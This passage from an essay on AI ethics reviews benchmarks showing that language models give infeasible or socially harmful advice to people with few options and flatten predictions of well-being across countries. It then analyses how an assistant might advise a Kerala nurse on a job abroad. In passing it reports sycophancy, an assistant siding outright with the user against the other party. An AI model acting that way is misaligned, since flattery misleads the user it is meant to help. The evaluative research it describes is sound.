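A different standard, based on capabilities, is whether an AI system widens or narrows people's real opportunities. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) proposes judging AI tools by their effects on Nussbaum's ten central capabilities. These effects depend on what Sen and others call conversion factors, the personal, social and environmental conditions that let people turn a resource into an opportunity. For example, advice to see a doctor is of little use to someone who lives six hours from a clinic.

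Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *HearsayBench*, turned this idea into a test of advice. They wrote 400 messages as if from people in over 80 regions, based on reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations. Each message leaves out the main obstacle in the person's life, because people seldom explain what everyone around them knows. In one, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning. She doesn't mention that she lives in Afghanistan, where the government bars girls over twelve from secondary school. People from 37 countries checked 200 of the messages and recognised the situation in 94.5 per cent of them.

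Iranmanesh and colleagues then had 15 models answer all the messages, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Every model did better at recognising the person's situation than at recommending something the person could do (feasibility), where scores were on average 0.81 points, or 24 per cent, lower. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored almost as well for feasibility (4.17) as for recognition (4.41). It scored 4.76 for tone but only 2.68 for avoiding social harm, such as punishment by the user's family or employer, and no model scored above 3.07 on that measure.

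Some of the errors seem to come from applying a local form of autonomy where it doesn't fit. When a Pakistani child in hereditary debt bondage at a brick kiln asked for help, models advised him to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this the individual agency fallacy, the assumption that a person is free to negotiate. The advice overlooked the fact that talking things over would not free him. Correcting this mistake doesn't require a different list of goods, since any of the three philosophers would want the child to be free.

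HearsayBench is therefore good evidence that models give unsafe advice to people with few options, but weaker evidence of cultural bias. All the messages are in English, and only about 11 per cent concern Europe or other high-income regions. To show that models favour Western users, researchers would need to compare people in rich and poor countries who have equally few options. The benchmark also deliberately uses hard cases, so it doesn't show how often ordinary advice goes wrong.

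### Predicting how satisfied people are

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, also tested whether four models could predict people's life satisfaction. They used World Values Survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries, and gave the models a description of each person that included country, income and health. The models were wrong by between 1.57 and 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other people's answers in the same survey.

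The models also made countries look too similar. After allowing for individual circumstances, countries' average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States. They failed to predict the high satisfaction that people report in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and most of the low satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Income makes more difference to satisfaction in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same effect everywhere.

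The models' picture of well-being was not simply individualist. All four underestimated how strongly people's sense of freedom goes with satisfaction. Three overestimated the benefit of education, and the models also gave too much weight to whether people consider democracy important. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that models rely on how closely ideas are associated in text. To test this, they gave the models invented research linking satisfaction to, for example, hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion, then asked about situations whose wording fell between the two. Three of the four models extended the pattern smoothly to the new situations.

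These errors are about survey answers. If Mexicans use the top of the scale more freely than Ethiopians, a model that misses the difference may have misjudged how people answer rather than how well they live. The models in this study are also old now.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, compared how much satisfaction varied in six newer models' predictions and in the answers of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. Within income groups, the standard deviation averaged 2.17 points for people's answers and between 0.86 and 1.64 for the models' predictions, which is 24 to 60 per cent lower. But the models got much of the pattern right, as all six reproduced the finding that satisfaction varies more among poorer people than among richer people.

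Part of the reduction in spread comes from the task. Powdthavee asked each model for the answer that the person would most likely give, and a best guess leaves out differences that the description can't explain. If a regression explains a quarter of the variance in people's answers, its predictions have half the standard deviation of those answers (the square root of 0.25). Powdthavee found that regressions compressed the answers too. So the result doesn't show that the models underestimate how much people differ, but anyone who used their predictions in place of a survey would find far too few very unhappy people.

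The results of the two studies are a reason not to let an assistant infer what a user cares about from a few facts such as her age, income and country. But neither study tested advice. A model that predicts satisfaction badly could still give good advice by asking the user about herself. Even a model that predicts it perfectly could press everyone towards the same kind of life.

### A job abroad

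Suppose a 26-year-old nurse in Kerala, in southern India, has an offer from a hospital in Dublin. Her parents want her to stay, and she asks an assistant whether to take the job.

The assistant could tell her that it is her life, she should set boundaries, and her parents will come round. That advice mistakes a local form of autonomy for the general good. She may want her parents' blessing more than she wants the job. The advice also assumes that she is free to leave, but her family may have borrowed money for her training and may be relying on her wages. The assistant has also heard only her side. In Anthropic's study, one common form of sycophancy was agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong.

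The assistant could instead mention only general goods, and suggest that she weigh her career, family, health and finances. This advice isn't parochial, but it would apply almost as well to someone choosing between two flats. It gives her no reason to prefer going or staying, and she presumably already knew that work and family both matter. If the assistant then recommends Dublin, it must have weighted these goods in a way she can't see.

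Or it could guess her values from her country, tell her that family comes first in Indian culture, and suggest a hospital nearby. This risks stereotyping her, and it takes her parents' side in an attempt to be respectful. Kerala has sent nurses abroad for decades, so the guess may be wrong even about her neighbours. Dennis and Clancy (2022), in *Intercultural Ethics for Digital Well-Being*, warn social media designers against either ignoring cultural differences or giving them too much weight. They add that people's values don't reliably show which cultural group they belong to. In one of their examples, a founder of Baidu said that concerns about privacy were alien to Chinese consumers, and Chinese internet users rebuked him.

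Even an accurate figure for her country could mislead. Suppose 70 per cent of nurses in her position would rather do as their parents wish. Someone who has already decided to stay has little reason to consult an assistant, so perhaps 10 per cent of these nurses might ask, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Of every 100 nurses, the assistant would then hear from 7 who would rather defer and 12 who would not. If it assumed that each of them wanted to defer, it would be wrong about 12 of the 19, or about 63 per cent.

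A better answer would begin by asking whether she would go if her parents agreed, what they are afraid of, what would happen if she went without their agreement, and whether she could then come back. The assistant can use the list of goods as a checklist, so that it doesn't forget to ask about money or friends. If she wants a recommendation immediately, it can give a conditional one. If her parents would be sad but would still call her every Sunday, and she would go gladly with their blessing, she has good reason to accept. If they would never speak to her again, she might first ask the hospital about a one-year contract, or ask an aunt to talk to her parents.

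Like Nussbaum's list, this answer isn't neutral, because it leaves the decision to the nurse even though her parents may think it belongs to the family. An assistant that gives this answer should not pretend to have no view.

Developers could test for these errors by sending the same message from a nurse in Kerala, Manila and Cork, keeping the details of her salary, debts and parents identical. If the recommendation changed, the assistant would be guessing from the country. They could then add a sentence in which the nurse says she would be miserable without her parents' blessing, and see whether the three answers converged. Nurses who had faced the same choice, including some who went and some who stayed, would be good judges of the answers.
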